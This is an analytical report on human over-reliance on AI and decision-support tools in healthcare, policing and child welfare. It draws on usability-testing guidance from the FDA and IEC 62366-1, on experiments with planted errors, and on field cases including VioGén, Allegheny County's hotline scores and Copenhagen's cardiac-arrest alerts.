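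Each group had only 30 people, so a small benefit from the writing step could have gone undetected. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so the simple warning may have made people reluctant to accept any recommendation, as the banner did with Operator A.

Long AI-written documents are harder to check than a label. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. For each task, an AI produced a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

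Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group had the lowest over-reliance and the what-if group the highest, and the difference between these two was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore supports the assumptions question over the what-if question, but gives much weaker support for asking either question at all. Users nevertheless perceived the what-if question as more helpful.

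A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group after adjustment. Tasks with errors had lower raw accuracy than other tasks, but higher accuracy after adjustment. If the second analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback, that would explain both reversals and mean that the assumptions question did beat the control. Until someone settles this, providers shouldn't cite the study as proof that the question works.

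*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a lighter approach, an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. Four people tried it, and their comments suggested that it made them more aware of what they had reused. The main experiment, with 47 people, measured how much they borrowed from the AI, which may be sensible when its suggestions are correct. None of the suggestions were wrong, so the experiment did not test whether people would have caught an error.

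### Planting errors to test vigilance

Most of these experiments relied on errors the researchers had planted. A hospital could do the same to find out whether its nurses still check the triage tool. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs. The deployer then analyses how people respond, both before the system goes live and as part of training.

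The guide's example is an insulin pump system that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA suggests that the provider describe the mode in its manuals, so it fits naturally in an interface description.

According to AESIA, the provider should make the mode available only in test environments, because in live use it could induce a real error. The test environment can use the same kind of data and cases as the real one, but nurses who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than they do on a real night shift.

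The deployer needs to score responses to correct labels as well as to planted errors. A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a nurse catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the nurse's true catch rate is about 35% to 93%. Giving the same test to 40 nurses would be much more useful for comparing two versions of the screen.

In airport security, threat image projection software inserts fictional weapons or explosives into X-ray images while screeners check real bags. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as real weapons are. The fictional threats make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback.

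Projected images also let airports count hits and misses. Airports can't do this for real threats, because nobody knows how many got through. It is much harder to establish that a screener who catches more projected images also catches more real weapons, since there are so few real weapons to compare.

The cost-benefit account of checking gives a reason to try planting errors in AI outputs. In the earlier example, a check caught half of the tool's errors, and each accepted error lost the nurse ten minutes. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves an average of 3 seconds, so a 5-second look at the readings isn't worthwhile. If planted errors raise the share of wrong labels to 3%, a check saves 9 seconds and is worthwhile, provided that the nurse loses as much time by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

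The main objection is that a planted label would concern a real patient. An airport can hold a bag until the screener has read the message. A triage tool could likewise withdraw a false "can wait" label as soon as the nurse accepted it, but if that safeguard failed, the test would send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. Nurses might also dismiss a genuine error as a test, or reject correct labels because they expect planted ones.

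For triage, these risks seem to outweigh the benefit of testing in live use. A safer option is to plant errors where the output can no longer affect anyone, such as in the sample of last night's labels that a nurse reviews in the morning. This would measure vigilance only during the review, but the cases would be realistic.

### When a second person confirms

Requiring a second person to agree also makes acceptance harder. Article 14(5) requires this for some biometric matches. If two nurses each miss 30% of wrong labels, and their misses are independent, only 9% of wrong labels will get past both.

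The two nurses' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong labels are obvious and each nurse misses 10% of those, while the other half are plausible and each nurse misses 50%. Each nurse still misses 30% overall, but if they check separately, 13% of the wrong labels get past both. If the second nurse just trusts the first, 30% do.

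If the two reviewers see the same AI output, they have another reason to make the same mistake. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement between radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 when radiologists saw the AI's output first and 0.49 when they made a judgment before seeing it. The radiologists worked separately, so seeing the same output probably made their answers more similar.

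The effect was not large, and some of the extra agreement came from radiologists reaching the same right answers. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, the kappas when the AI was wrong were 0.37 and 0.35, too close to show that a shared output makes people converge on its errors. The results give a reason to doubt that reviewers who see the same output judge independently, but they don't show how many errors a second reviewer would miss.

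Even independent reviewers may not catch enough of an AI system's errors if its output is persuasive. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists misrated about 80% of the images that the AI had rated wrongly. If two such readers made errors independently, both would misrate about 64% of those images.

The rule for involving a second person also matters. If the nurse asks a colleague only when in doubt, the colleague never checks wrong labels that the nurse accepted without hesitation. If two nurses review every label but discuss only their disagreements, an error they both accepted will not come up.

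In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double-read mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. A provider could adapt this design by adding a condition in which only one of the two readers sees the AI's output, and counting the errors that neither catches. If that condition had the fewest such errors, the interface should hide both the AI's output and the first reader's answer from the second reader until the second has recorded a judgement.

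### Better judgement or more reluctance

Two of the experiments provide enough information to estimate how a step changed discrimination. The acceptance rates below for right outputs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment are calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on the AI's mistakes. The figures from Fogliato and colleagues cover only the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

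| Step | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, meals | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 8 → 19 points |
| Judgement first, X-rays | 96% → 94% | 38% → 34% | 58 → 60 points |

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept the AI's advice, and the drop was much larger when the AI was wrong. This means they got better at telling right advice from wrong, though they were online participants doing an unfamiliar task. In the X-ray experiment, the 2-point improvement is well within the margin of error. Asking the specialists to judge first mainly made them less likely to accept the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong.

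Helping people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones can still cause many needless overrides if errors are rare. Suppose an AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 outputs and people behave as they did with the meals. Cognitive forcing would prevent about 10 accepted errors and cause 47 needless overrides, so it would reduce harm only if an accepted error were at least about five times as bad as a needless override.

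The ratio improves if operators go through the step only where errors are likely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forms of forcing only in the small fraction of cases where they should help most. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were in the half of the outputs with the lowest confidence. If the 60 errors were spread in the same way and the step applied only to that half, it would prevent about 8 accepted errors and cause 22 needless overrides. Compared with applying the step to every output, that keeps most of the benefit with less than half the needless overrides, assuming that operators don't start accepting the other outputs without checking them.

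## Usability testing of medical AI before release

A company has to test its finished interface on people like its own users to find out whether those users will catch errors, because experiments with meals or dog X-rays can't show this. Makers of medical devices have the most practice at such testing, because a badly designed control can harm a patient even when the device works as intended.

Two documents describe most of the procedure. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale. IEC 62366-1 is an international standard that, according to FDA slides, covers the usability engineering process, accompanying documents and training. Their steps are much the same but have different names.

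| Step | FDA's term | Term in IEC 62366-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe who will use the device, and where | Users and use environments | Use specification |
| Find the errors that could cause harm | Critical tasks | Hazard-related use scenarios |
| Test early designs | Formative evaluation | Formative evaluation |
| Test the final design | Human factors validation testing | Summative evaluation |

The FDA is mainly concerned with whether people can use a device safely and effectively, not whether they enjoy using it. This priority is sensible because participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment caught the fewest errors with the designs they liked most.

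### Users, tasks and dangerous errors

The maker starts by describing the users, the setting and the interface. For the triage tool, the users include nurses, the shift leader who can switch the tool off, and the technician who installs it. The setting is noisy, with many other devices that have their own alarms. The FDA's definition of the interface covers everything users see, hear and touch, along with labelling, training and the "logic of operation" of each component. The triage tool's 60-second default is part of that logic.

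Next, the maker breaks the use of the device into tasks. The FDA's example is a blood glucose meter with seven tasks. The first is inserting a test strip, and the last three are reading the value, interpreting it and choosing an action. Over-reliance would occur in these mental steps, which a maker could easily leave out if it listed only the buttons people press.

For each task, the maker asks what users might get wrong, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. The answers make up a use-related risk analysis. Part of one for the triage tool might look like this.

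| Task | Possible error | Possible harm | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter symptoms | Types them into another patient's file | Urgent patient waits | Yes |
| Compare the label with the readings | Accepts a wrong "can wait" | Urgent patient waits | Yes |
| Change a label | Presses "Change" too late, and nothing happens | Urgent patient waits | Yes |
| Print the queue for the next shift | Prints it twice | None | No |

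A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The FDA puts more weight on the severity of harm than on its probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors can be found only by watching people use the device. Makers can also look for known problems in complaint files and the FDA's database of device incidents.

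What the maker expects of the nurse determines whether the second row appears. The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. It must also lead to a result the user didn't expect, cause harm or be capable of causing it, and not be due solely to a device failure. If the maker instructs nurses in the manual to compare each label with the readings, a nurse who accepts a wrong label without looking has made a use error. If the instruction is just to follow the label, the nurse did what the maker expected, and the maker could argue that only the device failed.

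A maker could therefore leave over-reliance out of its analysis by expecting very little of the operator. The FDA recommends that makers evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse as far as possible, so a reviewer would have grounds to object. But the reviewer would first need to know what the nurse is supposed to check, which is a good reason to include that in any interface description.

In later draft guidance on what to submit, the FDA recommends that makers explain, where appropriate, the presence or absence of critical tasks. A company that found none would then be expected to justify that conclusion.

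### Revising the design

Makers can test early versions informally to find flaws while they are still easy to fix. In these formative evaluations, participants may think aloud, employees may take part, and a paper mock-up may be enough.

For each hazard, the FDA follows an order of preference from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. Applying this order to the 60-second default might produce these options.

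| Preference | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Make the design itself safer | Each label waits until the nurse confirms it |
| Second | Add protection | A sound warns the nurse before the label takes effect |
| Third | Give users information | The manual and the training explain the default |

Information comes last because users have to remember it or look it up, and they forget their training over time. Making users aware of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions, would usually belong in the third row, so a maker that relied on a warning about the bias would be using the weakest kind of measure on the list.

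One of the FDA's examples in the first category is automating functions that people tend to get wrong by hand. Bainbridge's objection applies here, because automation removes the manual error but leaves someone to catch the machine's errors. The FDA recommends testing whether a measure has introduced new hazards, and over-reliance is an obvious one to look for in an AI system.

### The final test

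The validation test uses the final design and includes every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses and shift leaders do different things with the triage tool, the test would include at least 15 of each. The manufacturer's employees generally can't take part, and participants should live in the United States if the device is sold there.

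Test conditions should be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, with distractions and several simultaneous alarms if users will face them. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour, or sometimes a day or more, so they have time to forget some of it. They can consult the manual, but nobody tells them to. Thinking aloud is not acceptable at this stage because people don't normally do it at work. It might also make a nurse examine a label more carefully than usual, much as cognitive forcing does.

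Observers record errors, signs of confusion and "close calls", in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time. Testers then interview the participants and ask about every error. They also ask directly about knowledge that is hard to observe, such as whether a nurse knows that the tool is less accurate for children.

The test should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could eliminate or reduce. If serious errors remain, the maker has to show that reducing them further isn't possible or practical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. The maker can't rely on a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version, or on extra instructions or training without evidence that they work.

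The maker then reports the results to the FDA. The recommended report has eight parts, including the interface description, known problems with similar products, the risk analysis and the details of the final test. It also covers the remaining errors and their causes.

When a maker changes a device already on sale, it should analyse every user interaction that the change affects and use that analysis to decide whether to retest. An update that let triage labels take effect without confirmation would change a critical task even though the model stayed the same. The EU's July 2026 amendment gives no comparable guidance on interface changes.

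### What 15 users can reveal

If each user has a probability *p* of making an error, and *n* users attempt the task once each, the chance of seeing the error at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This assumes that the users act independently and that the observers notice every error.

| Probability of the error per user | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
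| 25% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

A test with 15 people is good at finding controls that confuse many users. If a quarter of nurses can't find the override button, the test will almost certainly reveal it. The test will probably miss an error that one nurse in a hundred makes, although that error would happen about 100 times if nurses performed the task for 10,000 patients. Even when none of the 15 makes a particular error, its true rate could be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

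The test can use a small number of participants because it isn't meant to estimate error rates. The FDA recommends analysing the results qualitatively, by working out why each error happened and whether a different design would prevent it. If one nurse presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike, that is enough to justify changing one of them.

### Why over-reliance can escape the test

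Over-reliance is harder to find because it can happen only when the output is wrong. Suppose the triage tool mislabels 2% of patients and each test nurse handles 20 simulated ones. Each nurse then has a 67% chance (0.98<sup>20</sup>) of never seeing a wrong label. About ten of the 15 nurses would have no opportunity to over-rely on the tool, so observing no over-reliance in the test would be little evidence that they wouldn't over-rely on it in practice.

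The maker therefore has to deliberately include wrong labels in the test. This fits the FDA's recommendation to consider rare situations in which errors could cause serious harm. If every nurse gets one wrong label and each has a 30% chance of accepting it, at least one nurse will accept a wrong label in more than 99% of tests.

The test would then show that over-reliance occurs, but not how common it is. If 5 of 15 nurses accept the wrong label, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Suppose the maker redesigns the screen and only 2 of 15 new nurses accept the wrong label. A difference at least that large would arise about 39% of the time if the two screens were equally good, so the result would be weak evidence that the redesign helped. Showing each nurse more wrong labels would make the estimates more precise, but would also make the test less like ordinary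 work.

It is also harder to find the cause when a nurse accepts a wrong output than when a nurse presses the wrong button. A nurse who says "I assumed it was right" may have been influenced by the wording of the label, the position of the readings, the time limit or the tool's good record. A nurse who never noticed the error can't explain it at all, and the FDA warns that participants may make several errors and report no problems afterwards.

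Over-reliance that develops slowly is the hardest kind to detect in a usability test. Suppose nurses accept 10% of wrong labels in their first week and 50% after six months of seeing mostly correct ones. New users in a test would probably accept one or two wrong labels out of 15, and the maker might reasonably attribute these to chance or inexperience. Waiting a day between training and testing lets people forget some of the manual, but it can't reproduce six months of experience with a reliable tool.

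A maker could make testing more like actual use by recruiting nurses who have used an earlier version for months, or by running much longer sessions. The FDA also allows tests in actual use where simulation isn't adequate, but it cautions that participants in clinical studies usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, so they may be more careful.

### What the FDA's draft on AI adds

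The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) applies this approach to devices that contain AI models. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so it was still unfinished in October 2026.

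In its draft guidance, the FDA calls for a description of what information users receive, when they receive it and how the device presents it, and suggests several ways to provide that description.

| Suggested material | What it could show for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Pictures of the interface | The queue, a label, an alert and the manual mode |
| Written description | What each element does and who can use it |
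| Sequence of user actions and device responses | The label appears, 60 seconds pass, and the patient moves |
| Example outputs across the expected range | "Urgent", "can wait", and the message for missing data |
| Recorded demonstration | A nurse handling three patients while an alert sounds |

The third row is the most useful for judging reliance. A proper sequence would show the default, which a screenshot does not. AESIA's checklist for the EU's interface description has no equivalent item.

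The FDA recommends that device makers describe how much the device automates compared with current care. It also recommends that they list the settings users can change, who can change them, and how other users can tell which setting is active. A nurse who doesn't know which alert threshold the hospital chose can't know how seriously to take an alert.

The FDA's draft calls for much more detail than the EU's "basic description of the user-interface". The gap is smaller than that phrase suggests, because Annex IV covers oversight measures and test results under other points. The FDA also wants evidence that a risk control works to be separate from the description of the screen. But its draft makes it harder to leave timing out of the interface description.

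Example outputs work best for a device with a fixed set of labels, because a few examples can't represent everything a chatbot might write. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for feedback on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices.

### Usability and transparency in the appendices

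The appendix on usability is mainly for makers whose devices have no critical task, and who may therefore not need to submit a full validation report. When makers use a usability evaluation to support a risk control, the FDA recommends that it show that users can find information and apply it. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they did next. Such a study could measure over-reliance, provided some outputs were wrong and the researchers reported those cases separately.

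The appendix also notes that users may be unable to verify a recommendation from a complex model. Recommendations are harder to interpret when users have little training, when they must act urgently, or when updates change the model. A temporary nurse using the triage tool on a busy night after an update could face all three conditions.

In another appendix, on transparency, the FDA warns that explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users if the maker hasn't designed and tested them well for those users. This is consistent with the experiments on persuasive explanations. The FDA adds that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

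Some of the draft's arguments for transparency are less convincing. The FDA notes that suitable transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards can increase trust and understanding. A model card is a short, standard summary of what a model is for, how it performs and where it may fail. Greater understanding is useful, but Lee and See's advice to aim for appropriate trust, not simply more trust, applies here too.

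The sample card has entries for accuracy, known failure modes, under-represented patients and the degree of automation. It lists human-factors testing as one possible way to check that the model meets users' needs, but has no separate entry for how often test users accepted wrong outputs. A maker could add this in one line, such as "wrong output accepted by 5 of 15 nurses".

### An invented device summary

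The FDA's example of a public device summary describes an invented product that screens for "Disease X" from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The summary covers the model in detail. The training data came from the records of 30,000 patients, and the validation study used 25,000 others from five health systems. The model flags 87% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity, with a confidence interval of 83% to 89%) and clears 83% of those without it.

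The summary's only sentence on human factors states that the maker tested usability and provided the documentation that the 2016 guidance recommends. A hospital reading it would not learn how many clinicians took part, whether they saw any wrong results, or how they responded to those results. The full human-factors report might contain all of this, but it goes to the FDA.

The summary does include the wording of the outputs, which an EU interface description might leave out. A positive result begins "Presence of Disease X" and advises further evaluation to establish a diagnosis. Only 56% of positive results are correct, so the opening phrase sounds far too certain. The advice is appropriate, but a usability test would be needed to find out whether busy clinicians read that far.

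Even the 56% depends on how common the disease is. In the group of patients behind that figure, 20% had it. If the same software screened a population in which 2% had it, only about 9% of positive results would be right:

(0.87 × 0.02) ÷ (0.87 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98) ≈ 0.09

A clinician who learned to trust positive results where a disease is common would over-rely on them where it is rarer, even with the same model and screen. A usability test should therefore tell participants what kind of patients they are seeing, and the summary should state how common the disease was among the test patients.

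### When the screen decides whether software is a device

Some clinical decision-support software doesn't go through FDA review because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, but not software that analyses medical images or signals from equipment such as a patient monitor. To qualify, the software must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

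The interface can affect whether the law treats a program as a medical device. For example, a program might recommend a drug based on a patient's written record. A doctor can review the basis for the recommendation if the program shows the relevant facts and the guideline it applied. If it shows only the drug's name, the doctor can't, and the same program would probably count as a device.

The FDA's guidance on this exclusion, revised in January 2026, also covers time pressure and automation bias. A doctor who must act immediately may not have time to review what the screen shows, and urgency makes it more tempting to follow the recommendation. The triage tool would have trouble qualifying for the exclusion, both because it analyses monitor readings and because nurses act on its labels within minutes.

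The exclusion helpfully gives makers a reason to show the basis for a recommendation. But it depends on whether professionals can review that basis, not on whether they do, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source link. Software that qualifies for the exclusion isn't a device, so its maker doesn't have to show the FDA whether clinicians review the basis in practice.

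## Evidence from systems in daily use

Logs from a working system can show how often operators go against its outputs. They cover real cases, real workloads and months or years of experience, which a usability test can't reproduce. But they usually don't record which outputs were right.

### What an override rate can show

Prescribing software is a simple example. A doctor orders a drug, the software shows an alert that it may interact with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor either cancels the order or overrides the alert. Suppose two hospitals each log 1,000 alerts, 100 of them about a real danger, and doctors at each hospital override 900.

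| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about real dangers heeded (of 100) | 95 | 10 |
| Needless alerts heeded (of 900) | 5 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 99% | 90% |

Doctors at the first hospital read the alerts, and their override rate is high because the software interrupts them too often. Doctors at the second hospital follow a tenth of all alerts, regardless of whether the alerts matter.

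To tell the hospitals apart, reviewers could use the patients' records to judge whether each override was right, but they would also need to count the real dangers among all the alerts and how many of those the doctors heeded. Judging the overrides alone can mislead. At the second hospital, reviewers would find that 90% of overrides were right because most alerts there are needless, even though the doctors ignored 90 of the 100 real dangers.

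A low override rate does not show whether operators are catching a system's errors. If the system is right 98% of the time, operators who override every error and nothing else will override 2% of its outputs, but operators who choose outputs at random could have the same rate. Operators who have stopped checking the outputs may override even fewer.

### Risk ratings by Spanish police

Spanish police rarely change the ratings assigned by VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. In September 2026 it held about 111,000 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and fills in a form, which had 35 questions in the version introduced in 2019. The system adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others, and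 assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide, from follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance.

Spanish police officers leave the VioGén system's rating unchanged in about 95% of cases. Both Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* trace this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The form changed several times between 2014 and 2024, so a new count would be more informative.

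The rules for overrides also make the figure harder to interpret. The Interior Ministry's *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020) allowed officers to raise the automatic result but not lower it. The current rules from the ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) keep that restriction and add detail.

| Current rule | Effect on the override rate |
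|---|---|
| Officers can raise a rating but not lower it | An officer who thinks a rating is too high still counts as accepting it |
| Officers see the rating before deciding whether to raise it | The rating may shape the judgement that is supposed to check it |
| A change must rest on signs that the form's questions don't cover | An officer who would weigh the same answers differently has no grounds for an override |
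| Officers can redo the initial form, within 72 hours, before the file goes to court | A corrected answer can change the rating without counting as an override |

Some of these rules may not have applied in 2014, but they show why a 95% acceptance rate doesn't mean that officers agreed with 95% of the ratings or accepted them without thinking. The rate does show that the override seldom affected the result. Eticas also cites a finding that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload, as the attention account of complacency would predict.

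The New York Times' investigation found that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. The newspaper also found the ratings of 98 women whom current or former partners later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, at negligible or low risk.

The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It also said that homicide is rare and hard to predict, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of that fall VioGén caused.

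In 2024, 83% of active cases had a negligible or low rating, compared with 56% of the women who were later killed. This suggests that the ratings carry some information, though the comparison is rough because the killings span many years and police gave more protection to women with higher ratings. The figures also do not show how many of the 55 ratings an attentive officer could have corrected, because that depends on what evidence each officer had at the time.

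In January 2022, an officer near Madrid filled in the form after a man had beaten his wife with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. The police wrote in a report that the woman was tired and wanted to end the interview. A screen listing the sources the officer had not yet consulted might have helped more than a better override button, which would have been of little use if the officer lacked the facts to justify an override.

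The label can also mislead on its own. Eticas reports that the designers of an earlier version set the thresholds partly to match the police resources available for each level. "Low" reflected both the danger to the woman and the number of officers available, but nobody could tell that from the word. An officer who read "about one in seven women with this rating report further harm" might respond differently from one who read only "low".

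Ratings also influence people who never used the form. In a 2016 case near Seville, a judge refused a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. The husband killed his wife about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against the state. The New York Times reports that VioGén had rated her risk as negligible. In what appears to be the same case, del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes that the algorithm's result was "low" and that officers recorded the lowest level without further enquiries. If that account is correct, the officers replaced the automatic rating with a less accurate one. Nobody can check this from a log that stores only the final rating, so the log needs to keep the automatic rating, the final one and the reason for any difference.

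Spain has since introduced a new version, VioGén-2, which has four risk levels and no longer includes "negligible". The 2025 rules also require police to tell the woman her risk level and the most important indicators behind it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reported that, before this change, only 35% of the women interviewed knew their risk level. The change could improve safety, because a woman who is told which facts affected her risk level may notice that one is missing.

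López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme. The national share was 0.85% in 2021, so the low figure isn't new, and it doesn't in itself prove error. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the Interior Ministry is preparing another protocol with new risk factors. These may improve the ratings but would not by themselves lead officers to question them. Ujué Agudo, a researcher quoted by The New York Times, suggests that people state their own decision before seeing the system's. That might make officers' judgements more independent, but in the experiment with veterinary radiologists, deciding first mostly made people ignore the AI.

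### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a set of outputs they could identify as wrong, which the Spanish figures lack. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, meaning that a social worker will investigate. From August 2016, most cases came with a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, for the risk of events such as the child's removal from home. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, which a worker could override only with a supervisor's approval.

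The county later discovered that the tool had used some wrong data, including zeros where records existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen for 11,802 referrals with the scores the tool should have produced. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

The workers took the tool into account, but they didn't simply follow what it displayed. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Of the cases whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before and 71% after.

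| Cases | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases with the mandatory label on screen | 66% |
| Cases where the label appeared by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode the label in 34% of all cases that carried it, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the label appeared by mistake, they overrode it in 43% of cases. A label counted as mistaken if it didn't match the correct score, whether or not the child needed an investigation. Some of the children in the other 57% of these cases may well have needed one, and workers might have ordered it without the label, so the 57% isn't a precise measure of over-reliance.

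The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger. In the 11–15 band, workers were about twice as likely to screen in a case if its score should have been higher. After investigation, the agency accepted more than half of those cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in the band. The workers had apparently identified families who needed help even though their scores were too low.

Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the score made no difference to these cases, it is hard to see how the tool raised the share from 58% to 71%. The cases with badly wrong scores may have been too few to reveal a difference, or unusual in other ways.

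De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. Workers could still open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was wrong. They had also heard the call, which wasn't used to calculate the score. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which newer employees might not have done. The study examined past decisions, so it could not test which of these reasons mattered.

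An interface description could record one way these conditions differ from VioGén's. An Allegheny worker had information that the score didn't use, and could decide against the score in either direction. A Spanish officer supplies the answers behind the rating, so the officer and the system are missing much of the same information. This probably explains part of the difference in override rates, though the two jobs differ too much for a direct comparison.

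The Allegheny screen didn't explain the score or display the values behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying those values might have helped workers notice the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. Workers compensated for many wrong scores one at a time, apparently without tracing them to a common cause. A deployer that regularly checked where overrides cluster might find such a fault sooner.

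### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Unlike these two cases, a randomised trial can show what would have happened without the system's output. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran one at Copenhagen's emergency medical service (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). A model analysed calls and estimated, every second, the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

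The model seemed likely to help because, across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The trial's main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
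| Dispatcher began giving CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the computer hid the alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. The alert therefore seems to have had little effect on how quickly most dispatchers recognised an arrest.

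The alert may still help, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a gain of 3 or 4 percentage points, which would matter to patients. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10 points. That gain turned out to be impossible in this group, because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without the alert, leaving room for at most 9.5 points.

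Even so, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on their screens. False alarms may be part of the reason. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert, 2,122 (82%) did not involve a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts they saw.

Following every alert might still have been acceptable. Across both groups, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Many false alerts concerned patients who received a full response anyway, so the 82% figure overstates how wasteful the alerts were. Whether recognising one more arrest justifies 28 extra dispatches depends partly on who else is waiting for an ambulance.

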